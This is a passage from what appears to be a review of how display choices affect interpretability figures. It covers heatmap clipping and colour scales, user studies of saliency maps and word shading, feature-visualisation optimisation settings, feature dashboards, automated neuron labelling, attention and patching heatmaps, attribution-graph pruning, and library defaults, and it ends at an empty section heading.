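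The paper's error margins treat every judgement as independent. But the 174 judgements in the first comparison came from only five people, so one doctor with a strong dislike of busy pictures could noticeably shift the result.

The doctors' preferences also don't show whether the displays improve diagnostic accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that it would have been better to measure the accuracy of doctors using the displays. They let doctors record a change of diagnosis after seeing the maps, but reported no results for this in the paper. Doctors may even prefer the less informative map. They could reasonably consider the notch irrelevant, but a map that highlights it exposes a possible fault in the model.

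The paper also describes its lower limit in two ways. According to the text, the software set values below the 30th percentile to zero, but according to a figure caption, it raised them to the 30th-percentile value. If that value were a tenth of the upper limit, the weakest 30% of pixels would have a brightness of 0 under the first description and about 26 under the second, unless a later step subtracted the minimum. Someone repeating the study would have to guess which version the doctors saw.

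Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy as their main outcome in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*. Five trainee radiologists each read 249 chest X-rays three times, at least a month apart, with help from commercial software that marks suspected abnormalities. The software's findings stayed the same, but the display varied. One version outlined each suspicious area and printed the software's confidence as a number. Another coloured the area from blue for low confidence to red for high, and a third combined the two. A specialist who also had the patients' CT scans supplied the correct answers.

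| | Abnormal X-rays correctly identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 68.2% | 75.2% |
| Heatmap | 70.3% | 76.5% |
| Both | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 77.8% |

The combined display was significantly better than the outline on both measures, while the heatmap alone did not differ significantly from either. False alarms hardly changed. The gain of 3.3 percentage points means that an average reader detected about five more of the 162 abnormal X-rays. With every display, the trainees also rejected many of the software's correct findings, which lowered their performance by far more than the choice of display changed it.

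In Hong and colleagues' study, three of the five trainees liked the combined display best, one the outline and one the heatmap, and they rated the combined display as the most tiring. The ophthalmologists' preference for outlines is therefore not evidence that outlines improve diagnosis. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because the chest X-ray software showed where it had detected something, not how much each pixel contributed to a score.

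A display can also introduce features that readers mistake for part of the photograph. *SketchXplain* (2026) reports one such case from a study of melanoma diagnosis, based on a single participant's comment. The participant saw a skin lesion under a greyscale mask and mistook the mask's uneven shades for colour variation in the lesion, which is a warning sign for cancer.

### Masks, contours and heatmaps

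Zhao and colleagues tested whether the type of display affects how well a Grad-CAM map seems to match an object in a photograph. They recruited 90 people, 41 of them college students and the rest from an online platform. Each person saw only one type of display: a binary mask, a set of contour lines, or a heatmap.

In each of the 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of one map in a grid, with the object outlined in a separate photograph. Masks differed only in their threshold, contours only in the lowest level drawn, and heatmaps only in their lower and upper limits. Participants selected every version they thought captured the object faithfully, which could be anywhere from none to all nine.

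To measure how well a map really matched, Zhao and colleagues marked the pixels above the midpoint between the map's minimum and maximum. They then compared this region $S$ with the object's true area $G$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S \cup G|}.$$

This measure, called intersection over union, is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match. Their model predicts the number of selections for each type of display $d$ from a straight line, plus terms for other properties of the map, the object and the participant:

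$$\text{selections} = a_d + b_d \cdot \text{IoU} + \dots$$

The slope $b_d$ measures how strongly people respond to a better match. The table also gives the average number of selections for maps that covered most of the object but spread far beyond it.

| Display | Slope | Extra selections when IoU rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | Average selections for maps that spread too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary mask | 4.36 | 1.3 | 2.63 |
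| Heatmap | 7.96 | 2.4 | 3.90 |
| Contours | 8.53 | 2.6 | 4.24 |

The type of display had no significant effect on its own, but it interacted significantly with the overlap between the map and the object, measured as intersection over union (IoU). When a map matched the object badly, people rejected it whatever the display. As the match improved, the number of selections rose nearly twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. If all three displays start with the same number of selections, heatmaps get about 1.4 more than masks at an IoU of 0.4. The study's rules for choosing maps kept the IoU below about 0.5, so it included no good matches.

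Zhao and colleagues suggest that people use the gradations in heatmaps and contours to discount weak areas, which masks show as strongly as everything else. For one map of a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the heatmaps, apparently ignoring the dimmer regions around the animal. Another participant, who saw masks of the same map, accepted only three.

However, more selections do not mean better judgement. In the maps that spread too far, at least three quarters of the highlighted region lay outside the object. People who saw heatmaps or contours accepted these maps more often than people who saw masks. They may have used the gradations sensibly or simply been more lenient.

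The sampling of the nine versions may also have favoured heatmaps. Mask thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so about half lay between 0.25 and 0.75. Heatmaps needed two limits, drawn evenly from all possible pairs, so their midpoint lay between 0.25 and 0.75 about three quarters of the time. The heatmap group therefore saw fewer extreme versions. This can't explain the result for contours, because their single setting was spread as evenly as the mask threshold.

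A second analysis examined which settings people accepted. For masks and contours, people favoured low thresholds, which enlarge the visible region, when the map covered too little of the object. They favoured higher thresholds, which shrink that region, when the map spread too far. They also accepted higher thresholds for contours than for masks.

For heatmaps, the lower limit mattered most. Changing the range's width around the same centre made little difference, so readers responded similarly to the full range from 0 to 1 and to narrower ranges centred on 0.5. This complicates the explanation about gradations, because a heatmap with limits of 0.4 and 0.6 looks much like a mask with a threshold of 0.5.

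These results matter for published figures because authors can choose the setting after seeing the map. If an attribution map spreads from a dog onto the grass, raising the lower limit can darken the grass and make it seem that the model relied only on the dog. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype that predicts, for each setting, whether people will agree that a map matches its object. They intended it to help designers anticipate readers' reactions, but it could equally help someone find the setting most likely to make readers agree.

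Participants in the study could compare nine versions, which readers of a paper usually can't. In early trials that showed one version at a time, answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order of the pictures. Readers' judgements of a single published heatmap may therefore be less stable than the main results suggest.

Changing only the colours has so far produced less clear results. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested 455 people on heatmaps in three colour maps. Participants with visual impairments performed about as well as the others but were less confident, and Cividis, the map designed for accessibility, did not close the confidence gap and sometimes widened it. But the task was very hard. Across all participants, the average of the hit rate (0.696) and the correct-rejection rate (0.332) was 0.514, where guessing would give 0.5. Scores this close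 to chance could hardly have fallen further, even if a colour map had made the heatmaps harder to read.

### Shaded words

Sundararajan and colleagues left text out of their paper, reasoning that authors can print a number for each word and so avoid the display problems of images. Most explanations of language models instead shade each word according to its attribution, and later experiments found that people's judgements of a word's importance do not reliably match its shading.

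Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English reviews. They told participants that a model had judged whether each review was positive or negative, and that redder words had influenced it more. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence was to the model. The shading was random and different for each participant, so long words were no redder on average than short ones.

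The analysis modelled perceived importance as a sum of curves, one for each property, with further terms for combinations of properties and for differences between participants and sentences:

$$\text{perceived importance} = f_1(\text{shading}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots$$

Shading ($f_1$) had by far the strongest effect on ratings, but people did not respond to shading alone, since several of the other curves were not flat. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. The initial rise may be because longer words get larger coloured boxes. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose slowly during the experiment.

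Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 new participants and real attributions from Integrated Gradients. The table shows which properties had a significant effect.

| Property | English reviews, random shading | German fact checking, random shading | English reviews, real attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
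| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Position in the experiment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's shading within its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capitalisation | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

With so many properties tested, an effect that appears in only one study could be due to chance or to that study's task. The effect of word length is the most dependable because it appears in all three studies.

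Because rank affected judgements, the same shade of red seemed less important when other words in the sentence were redder. In effect, participants were normalising each sentence. A shared scale keeps colours comparable across sentences, but readers may still judge each colour against the others in its sentence.

Some people also judged the text by their own sense of what should matter, instead of by the model's attributions. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they saw no reason why it should matter. Others treated very faint shading as no shading at all. A linear scale shades weak attributions faintly, so readers may dismiss words that contributed a little.

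Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies in the study with real attributions. One replaced the shading with a row of bars, which gave each word's value the same amount of space and showed the minimum and maximum. The bars almost completely removed the effect of word length but did not remove the effect of rank, although the researchers had expected the fixed limits to help.

For the other remedy, the researchers used the model from their first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened the words' colours to compensate. This removed the drift in ratings during the experiment but replaced the word-length bias with a different, equally distorting one. Most of the other biases remained under both remedies.

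Corrected shading is also a display transform, and an unusually complicated one, because two words with the same attribution can get different colours depending on their length or meaning. A colour bar could not show this, so a reader would need the whole correction model to recover the original values.

Neighbouring words affect ratings too. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a similar study, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, with 100 participants and 150 Wikipedia sentences. With random shading, a word's rating moved towards the shading of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase. For example, strong shading on "New" in "New York" could make a moderately shaded "York" seem more important. Unrelated neighbours on either side had the opposite effect, so a strongly shaded neighbour made the word seem less important.

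In a second experiment, Jacovi and colleagues used attributions from SHAP, a method that averages a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. Neighbouring words still influenced readers' judgements, but the pattern changed, and the word to the right of a phrase now had an effect. A single correction for neighbours would therefore be hard to design. Both experiments also reproduced the effect of word length using different texts. The study did not test whether bars or corrected colours would reduce the influence of neighbours.

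### Letting readers adjust the display

Because the ophthalmologists disliked both missed and irrelevant features, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a slider that lets each reader choose how much of the attribution to show. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues studied a similar control in *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), with 24 people whose knowledge of birds and machine learning varied. Participants used fixed and interactive mock-ups of explanations for a bird classifier. In one version of the heatmap, a slider changed the importance threshold, making a highlighted region grow or shrink.

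Half of the participants said that sliders like this one made the explanations less overwhelming by letting them control how much was visible. But participants did not rate their understanding of the model significantly higher with any of the interactive versions than with the fixed one. Panigrahi and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the slider version replaced the heatmap's colour gradient with a mask. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of control from the effect of losing the gradient.

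They recommend choosing the default view carefully, since readers should not have to use the controls to understand an explanation. A slider would at least show readers that the size of a highlighted region depends on a setting, but it could also mislead them. Zhao and colleagues' participants accepted whichever thresholds made a map fit the object, and a reader with a slider might likewise stop at the picture that confirms what they already believe.

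### Does telling readers about a transform help?

None of these experiments compared readers who were told about a display transform with readers who weren't, so they can't show whether disclosure changes readers' judgements. Studies of ordinary charts offer only indirect evidence. Participants in *Trustworthy by Design* (2025) tended to trust a chart more if it showed where its data came from. But a detailed caption could increase readers' trust in a heatmap even if they still misread the colours.

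A caption may not be enough. Participants in the first word-shading study knew that redder shading meant a more influential word, but word length still affected their ratings. The maintainers of InterpretML had also seen users overestimate weak effects even though a colour scale showed the true magnitudes. Both cases suggest that people can have the relevant information and not use it, although neither tested disclosure.

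A proper test would show readers the same attributions with and without a transform, and with and without a note about it, then ask questions with known answers. In the earlier worked example, clipping at 0.20 gives attributions of 1.00 and 0.20 the same full brightness. An uninformed reader would probably call them equal, while a reader who knows about the clipping should answer that they can't tell from the picture. With a square root transform, an informed reader could work out that a part at 45% of full brightness has about a fifth of the maximum attribution, though few people may do so.

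The existing measures could not detect such an improvement. The ophthalmologists reported which display they preferred, and Zhao and colleagues' participants judged whether a map matched an object; neither task required them to estimate an attribution. In the word studies, participants rated perceived importance on a scale with no correct answer, so the results can show that word length shifts ratings but not how accurate the ratings are. The experiments varied clipping, thresholds, colours and bars, but not gamma or logarithmic scales, where knowing the setting could help readers most.

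## What display choices sit inside feature visualisations and language-model figures?

A heatmap is drawn from attributions, so anyone who has them can redraw it with other settings. Software produces an optimised image by searching for one that makes a neuron respond strongly. The search settings help determine the image's contrast and colours, and there are no underlying attributions from which to redraw it. Figures about language models are closer to heatmaps, but they also involve rescaling, cropping and selection.

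### How software optimises an image to excite a neuron

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the standard approach. The software starts from random noise and uses derivatives to change the image in small steps that raise a neuron's activation (its numerical response). Most of the paper's images come from maximising a channel, which is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions.

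Without further constraints, the search usually ends in fine-grained noise that strongly activates the network but looks meaningless to a person, so practical code does more than adjust pixels. *Optimization Visualization* (ryanholbrook, 2021) adapts parts of Lucid, the library that Olah and colleagues released.

1. Start with small random numbers $z$, which set the strengths of wave patterns in three colour components.
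2. Multiply each number by a factor $s$ that is larger for broad waves than for fine ones.
3. Add the waves together to form an image (an inverse Fourier transform, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$).
4. Mix the three colour components into red, green and blue with a fixed matrix $M$.
5. Squash every value into the range 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function, the sigmoid $\sigma$.
6. Shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random.
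7. Run the network, change $z$ to raise the activation, and repeat from step 2.

Apart from a constant, the finished image is

$$x = \sigma\big(M\,\mathcal{F}^{-1}(s \odot z)\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. The network receives randomly shifted copies of $x$ throughout the search, so the choices in steps 2 to 5 affect both the picture and the neuron's response to it.

The frequency factor $s$ favours smooth shading. In an image of 128 by 128 pixels, the broadest wave gets a factor of 128, while a wave that alternates from pixel to pixel along a row gets 2. The same change in $z$ therefore has 64 times as much effect on the broadest wave as on the alternating one. Lucent, a version of Lucid for PyTorch, lets users raise this factor to a chosen power, which is 1 by default. A power of 2 would increase the ratio from 64 to 4,096.

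The colour matrix is based on ImageNet photographs, whose red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. The table shows what happens in ryanholbrook's code when one colour component is 2 and the other two are 0.

| Component set to 2 | Red | Green | Blue | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Light grey |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Muted brown |
| Third | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.53 | Greyish purple |

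Equal values produce a large change in lightness but only a small change in hue. The search can still reach vivid colours, but only with much larger values. A muted image is therefore weak evidence that a neuron does not respond to colour.

The sigmoid, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, limits contrast. It turns 0 into mid-grey (0.5), 2 into 0.88 and 4 into 0.98, so doubling $u$ from 2 to 4 raises the pixel value by only 0.10. Pixels near black or white also respond less to further optimisation. A small change in $u$ alters the pixel about 14 times less at $u = 4$ than at $u = 0$. Contrast can therefore depend on when the optimisation stops.

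Many researchers also penalise noise directly. One option is to maximise the activation minus a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$a(x) - \lambda \sum (x_i - x_j)^2.$$

A sharp edge from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.64 to the sum, but a ramp over the same range in eight equal steps adds only 0.08. A larger $\lambda$ therefore softens edges even if the neuron responds to them. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that such penalties suppress real edges along with noise. They also described learned priors, which use a second model to keep the image realistic. Learned priors give the most photographic results, but a viewer may not be able to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the prior.

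### How much the settings change the picture

Olah and colleagues found that optimising in the frequency and colour coordinates gave "quite different visualizations" from optimising pixels directly. They thought the new images looked much better, but warned that a fair comparison was hard because other settings also mattered.

They were unsure why the images differed. The new coordinates might only speed up the search, and ordinary optimisation would eventually reach the same image. In support of this, ordinary optimisation kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it had not finished. But the new coordinates might also steer the search towards a different solution, because the coordinates seemed to reduce fine noise even with all the other safeguards turned off. In that case, running the search for longer would not remove their influence.

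*Feature Accentuation* more directly compares three ways of representing an image. Its method starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever a feature responds to, while keeping the image close to the original in one of the network's layers. Adjusting pixels directly tended to produce noise, while the Fourier representation produced meaningful changes. The third representation, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave and lets the search change only its position. Its images were slightly noisier than the Fourier ones and had lower contrast.

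In this comparison, the network and the target were the same but the contrast differed. The researchers also tried six strengths of the constraint for each representation and chose the most natural-looking result, so their taste affected the images. In a test of 50 photographs on two networks, the range of strengths that visibly changed the image differed considerably between the networks but much less between photographs. Using the same strength on different models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

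### Generation settings and display transforms

Frequency factors, colour matrices, the sigmoid and noise penalties are generation settings because they act during the search, while the network is still responding to the image. A display transform changes the finished image, for example by enlarging it or stretching its contrast before publication.

Stretching a heatmap's contrast leaves the attributions unchanged. But an optimised image is an input to the network, so stretching its values from 0.4–0.6 to 0–1 creates a new input that may activate the neuron more or less than the original did. Anyone with the network can measure the difference by running both images through it.

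Generation settings are harder to remove. The sigmoid is reversible, since $u = \log\big(x/(1-x)\big)$ for any pixel value $x$ strictly between 0 and 1. But this only recovers a number used in the search, not a measure of how much the pixel matters to the neuron. Seeing what a different colour matrix or penalty would have produced requires running the search again.

The settings vary even between closely related programs. The table compares those that Olah and colleagues reported with the defaults in ryanholbrook's code.

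| Setting | Olah and colleagues | ryanholbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2,560 | 500 |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Random shift | Up to 16 pixels, then up to 8 | Up to 8 pixels |
| Random scaling factor | 0.95 to 1.05 | 1 to 1.1 |
| Random rotation | Up to 5° either way | Up to 1° either way |

A caption that names only the method would not distinguish these. Olah and colleagues stated their settings in a note that also covers the optimiser and the padding. The note does not mention squashing into the valid colour range, which Lucent's documentation describes. They also said they had enlarged some results to show artefacts, which is a display transform.

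To interpret the colours or contrast of a feature visualisation, a reader needs to know the image representation, the penalties and the number of steps. Reproducing the image also requires the exact target, the random changes and the starting point. A reader who only wants to know what the neuron responds to may learn more from seeing several images and from comparing the activation the image reached with the highest activation on real photographs.

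Olah and colleagues gave an example of how a single image can mislead. An image optimised for one channel showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the channel responded to the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges. The images shared a fur-like texture, and real photographs broadly confirmed that the channel responded to this texture, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

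Even a clear image may excite the neuron through an unusual pattern of activations in the network. *Feature Accentuation* compared activations inside the network and found that, across most layers, those for conventional feature visualisations correlated poorly with those for natural images of the same class. This problem comes from how the image is generated, so changing the final contrast would not correct it.

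### A percentile mask over an optimised image

Accentuating a photograph can suggest a feature that the network did not detect in it. In one example from *Feature Accentuation*, the software altered a photograph of an iguana towards "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph most inhibited. The image changed substantially, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. A photograph that already fits the target well may barely change.

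The paper's remedy is a mask that hides the accentuation where the feature has little attribution. The shared-scale formula from the first section turns each attribution into a value from 0 to 1, which sets how visible the accentuation is at that point. Suppose the lower percentile is an attribution of 0.1 and the upper one is 0.5.

| Attribution | Accentuation visible |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0% |
| 0.12 | 5% |
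| 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 5.00 | 100% |

The lower threshold hides weak responses, and the upper one hides how far the strongest responses exceed the rest. Raising the lower threshold can make a misleading school bus disappear, but it can also remove a faint response that did contribute. Because the percentiles come from many images, a photograph without the feature may show no accentuation.

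The software applies the mask after the search, so the mask is a display transform, unlike the colour matrix or the sigmoid. Someone with the unmasked image and the attributions can reapply the mask with other thresholds. The paper gives the formula and explains both percentiles, but does not state which values it used for its figures. It does state that the attributions came from Grad-CAM for misclassified photographs and from the feature's own activation map for hidden-layer features.

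### Shaded words on feature dashboards

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each neuron has an activation for each token. Researchers also study features that are not single neurons. EleutherAI, a research group, describes how sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into a sum of feature directions.

A feature dashboard shows example texts for a neuron or feature and shades each token by its activation. Full colour often marks the feature's own maximum activation. With this scaling, if one feature has a maximum of 0.25 and another has a maximum of 40, both maxima appear in the same full colour.

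| Token | Activation, feature A | Activation, feature B | Shade on own scale (both) | Shade on a shared 0–40 scale, A | Shade on a shared 0–40 scale, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.25 | 40 | 100% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Middle | 0.125 | 20 | 50% | 0.3% | 50% |
| Weak | 0.05 | 8 | 20% | 0.1% | 20% |

Features A and B look identical when each is shown on its own scale, although B's activations are 160 times as large. A shared scale shows this difference but makes A's pattern invisible. Per-image scales for heatmaps involve the same trade-off.

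There is a good argument for giving each unit its own scale. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022), a paper on image networks, points out that a maximum of 1 in one unit may matter as much to later layers as a maximum of 10 in another. It therefore divides each unit's activations by that unit's largest absolute activation across the whole dataset, which keeps zero at zero and preserves signs.

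Whether a small activation matters depends on what the model does with it. If the next layer multiplies feature A's maximum activation of 0.25 by 8 and feature B's maximum of 40 by 0.05, both have a maximum effect of 2. If it multiplies both by 1, B's maximum effect is 160 times as large. Readers can't tell from the raw maximums alone which feature matters more, but they need them to know that the activations differ in size.

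The function in ryanholbrook's code that draws activation maps for images fixes the colour range at 0 to 1. A feature that peaks at 0.25 would therefore use only the lowest quarter of that range. If a feature peaks at 40, all its values from 1 upwards would look the same.

The maximum also depends on which texts the software takes it from, as with shared limits for heatmaps. If the maximum is 40 because of one exceptional text, an ordinary peak of 4 gets only a tenth of full colour.

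Some parts of a dashboard avoid these problems by printing numbers. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts feature dashboards, lists tokens with positive and negative logits, the raw scores from which a language model calculates the probability of each possible next token. For one feature, the top two positive values are 1.88 for "Maximum" and 0.90 for "Titus", while the ten negative values listed run only from −0.67 to −0.57. A reader can see that "Maximum" stands out and that the order of the negative tokens means little. Shading each list relative to its own extreme value could make the top token in each list look equally important.

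### What the strongest examples leave out

Choosing which texts or images to show is also a display choice. The same Neuronpedia dashboard is based on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, far more than a person could inspect. Dashboards usually focus on the examples with the highest activations.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. The inputs that produce lower activations are often very different from those that produce the highest. One neuron in their image network responded most strongly to pictures related to snow, but its lower activations came from pictures related to dogs. A figure that showed only the top examples would leave out the dogs, even if it drew each activation accurately.

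To show the whole range, Oikarinen and Weng divided the activations into eight equal intervals between zero and the maximum, and plotted the fraction of inputs in each interval that belonged to each class. The chart gives every interval the same height, so it doesn't show how many inputs each one contains. If the lowest interval contained 10,000 pictures and the highest contained ten, a class that made up half of each would look the same in both, although it would have 5,000 pictures in one and five in the other. Oikarinen and Weng noted that the higher intervals contain far fewer inputs.

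Selecting strongly activating examples remains common in work on language models. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a neuron by the text segments that produce large activations, then tries to separate their different meanings, since one neuron can respond to several unrelated patterns. This can help when the selected segments mix meanings, but it would miss any meaning that appears only at low activations.

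### When another model reads the activations

Because language models have so many neurons, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, researchers have automated the task of describing them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed an influential method at OpenAI. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise how it works:

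1. Run a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, on 50,000 text examples and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Give the tokens and their activations to GPT-4, which writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Ask a model to predict the neuron's activations from that explanation alone.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations, usually by correlation.

The model that writes the explanation receives activations as numbers rather than as shaded text. According to EleutherAI, the prompt lists each token with its activation, one pair per line. Someone still has to choose how to scale the numbers, and that choice affects what the model can detect.

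*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which uses GPT-4o for the explanations, specifies how it scales activations. It sets negative values to 0, scales the rest so that the neuron's maximum is 10, and converts the results to discrete values. The paper states that this normalisation is based on earlier work. The text prompt therefore contains values altered by three transforms that are also used in heatmaps.

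With ordinary rounding, activations of 1.00, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.01 become 10, 2, 0 and 0 if 1.00 is the maximum. Every activation below 5% of the maximum becomes 0, even if thousands of tokens have such values. Negative activations also become 0, so the model receives the same value for an inactive neuron as for one with a strongly negative activation. Features with maxima of 0.25 and 40 would both get a 10 for their strongest token.

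Correlation would not reveal this last problem, because it stays the same when all the activations are multiplied by a positive constant. An explanation could get a perfect score without indicating whether the neuron's activations are large or small. Atkinson and Feucht also describe a stricter score, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how the language model's output changes. This score depends on the size of the activations, because the predictions must be in the original units. It takes a lot of compute, however, and Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation instead.

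Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* adapts the OpenAI method. A May 2025 modification added the top positive logits and a request for more concise explanations to the explaining model's prompt. Two labels for the same feature could therefore differ because of the prompts, even if the activations were identical.

### Attention maps

When a language model processes a token, each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones. In many models, the first token often receives most of this weight, whatever the text is about, which gives attention maps an unusually long tail. For example, a head might give the first token 0.92 and three others 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01.

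| Weight | Linear brightness (0–255) | Square-root brightness | Brightness with the first token removed and the rest rescaled to total 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 235 | 245 | Not shown |
| 0.05 | 13 | 57 | 159 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 36 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 26 | 32 |

The linear map correctly shows that the first token dominates, but it hides the pattern among the others. Removing the first token and rescaling the rest makes that pattern clear and keeps its proportions. It also makes a weight of 0.05 look like 0.63, so a head that puts only 8% of its attention on these tokens seems to put all of it there. Stating the removed share of attention in the caption could prevent this misreading.

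None of these versions shows how much each token contributed to the answer, and a better colour scale can't fix this. Attention weights determine how a head mixes information, but a token with a large weight may supply little information that affects the output.

### Normalised scores in patching heatmaps

Activation patching tests whether part of a model matters by copying its activation from one run into another. Researchers run the model on an original prompt and on an altered prompt that changes the answer. They then insert one activation from the original run into the altered run and measure how far the original answer returns. A heatmap typically shows this for many layers and token positions, using the normalised score

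$$r = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{altered}}}{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{altered}}},$$

where $d$ is usually the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. A score of 0 means no recovery, and 1 means full recovery.

| | Original | Altered | Patched | Recovery in logits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Prompt B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

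Both patches get the same colour, although one had 30 times the effect of the other. The score is correct, since each patch restored half of the difference, but readers can't tell from it that prompt B had almost no difference to restore.

Small denominators cause more trouble when researchers average over prompts. Suppose a patch recovers 0.6 out of a difference of 6 on one prompt and 0.18 out of a difference of 0.2 on another, giving scores of 0.1 and 0.9. "Average normalised recovery" could then refer to the mean of the two scores, which is 0.5, or to the total recovery divided by the total difference, which is $0.78/6.2$, or about 0.13.

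Using probabilities instead of logits also changes the score. If prompt A has only two possible answers, the logit differences of 4, −2 and 1 correspond to probabilities of 0.98, 0.12 and 0.73 for the right answer. This raises the normalised score from 0.5 to 0.71. The conversion uses the same sigmoid as the optimised images, but here it affects the measurement before anyone chooses a colour.

Normalised scores can also lie outside 0 to 1. A patch that raised prompt A's logit difference to 5.2 would score 1.2, and one that lowered it to −3.5 would score −0.25. A colour scale limited to 0–1 would show the first as exact recovery and the second as no effect, even though the second patch made the answer worse.

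### Pruning in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features inside a language model contribute to one another and to the output on a particular prompt. Each feature is a node, and each contribution is a connection between nodes. Full graphs can be too dense to read, so researchers prune the weaker nodes and connections, which is similar to turning a heatmap into a mask.

Suppose 100 connections lead into a node. Five contribute 8% each, and the other 95 share the remaining 60% equally. Drawing only the top five shows 40% of the attribution. A rule that keeps the strongest connections until they cover 80% would keep 69. If another node got 80% of its attribution from four connections, the same rule would keep only those four. The reader could then see which node has more concentrated inputs, whereas drawing the top five for each would make both look similarly simple.

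Losses also build up along a path. If pruning keeps 80% of the attribution at each of three successive steps, and the loss is spread evenly, the remaining paths carry $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the original attribution. When contributions have both signs, the share kept also depends on whether the software adds their absolute values or their signed values, which can cancel out.

Labelling the nodes adds another selection step. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* is an attempt to replicate the labelling method from Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. Its settings give the explaining model 24 tokens around the strongest activation, the token with that activation, and the top ten logits. If a feature responds because of a phrase 30 tokens earlier, the explaining model's input won't include the phrase, and the model may label the feature after the nearby words instead. A reader may then misinterpret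 the path through that node, even if the graph shows every connection at its correct strength.

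## What do software, papers and reporting checklists disclose now?

A researcher can draw a heatmap by calling a single library function. Unless the researcher changes the settings, the function's defaults determine how the heatmap handles sign, as well as its limits and colours. A caption that names only the attribution method omits these settings.

### Default settings in seven tools

Zennit keeps the sign, while Captum drops it. SHAP, a library for the attribution method of the same name, draws signed maps over a faint grey copy of the image. The *Saliency Library* from PAIR, a research group at Google, returns scaled numbers and leaves the plotting to the user. grad-cam's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* is the readme for a package of Grad-CAM and related methods. TorchCAM is a similar package, and its drawing function is in Fernandez's *Source code for torchcam.utils* (2020).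 The seventh tool, xai4mri, contains Hofmann's function for heatmaps over brain scans.

The details for SHAP and grad-cam come from third-party copies of their code, so current releases may differ. The SHAP code is from April 2024 and is hosted by Snyk, a software security company, while the grad-cam file is hosted on Hugging Face and has no version number.

| Tool | Version or date | Sign | Clipping | Limits of the scale | Further step | Colours | Colour bar |
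|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zennit | 1.0.0 | Keeps it | None | Minimum and maximum | None | Blue-white-red | None documented |
| Captum | June 2026 | Drops it | Top 2% of total attribution | 0 to the clipping threshold | None | White to blue | Off |
| SHAP | April 2024 | Keeps it | 99.9th percentile of absolute values | Symmetric around zero | None | Blue and red | On |
| PAIR | 0.2.1, March 2024 | One function drops it, another keeps it | A percentile, with no default in the readme | 0 to 1, or −1 to 1 | None | Up to the user | Up to the user |
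| grad-cam | Unversioned copy | Depends on the attribution method | None | Minimum and maximum | Divides the overlay by its largest value | Jet | None |
| TorchCAM (Fernandez) | July 2025 | Depends on the attribution method | None | Up to the user | Squares the values | Jet | None |
| xai4mri (Hofmann) | 2023–2024 | Keeps it | Setting of 0.01 | −1 to 1 | Gamma of 0.2 | Black through red to white for positive values | In the three-slice view |

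No two tools share the same combination of defaults, and some defaults depend on other settings. If a user asks Captum to show both positive and negative attributions, it switches to a scale that runs from red (negative) through white to green (positive). Its full red and full green have similar lightnesses (53 and 46), so lightness is little help to a reader who can't tell red from green. SignXAI, a library designed around signed attributions, uses a blue and red colour map centred on zero.

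### The same map under each default

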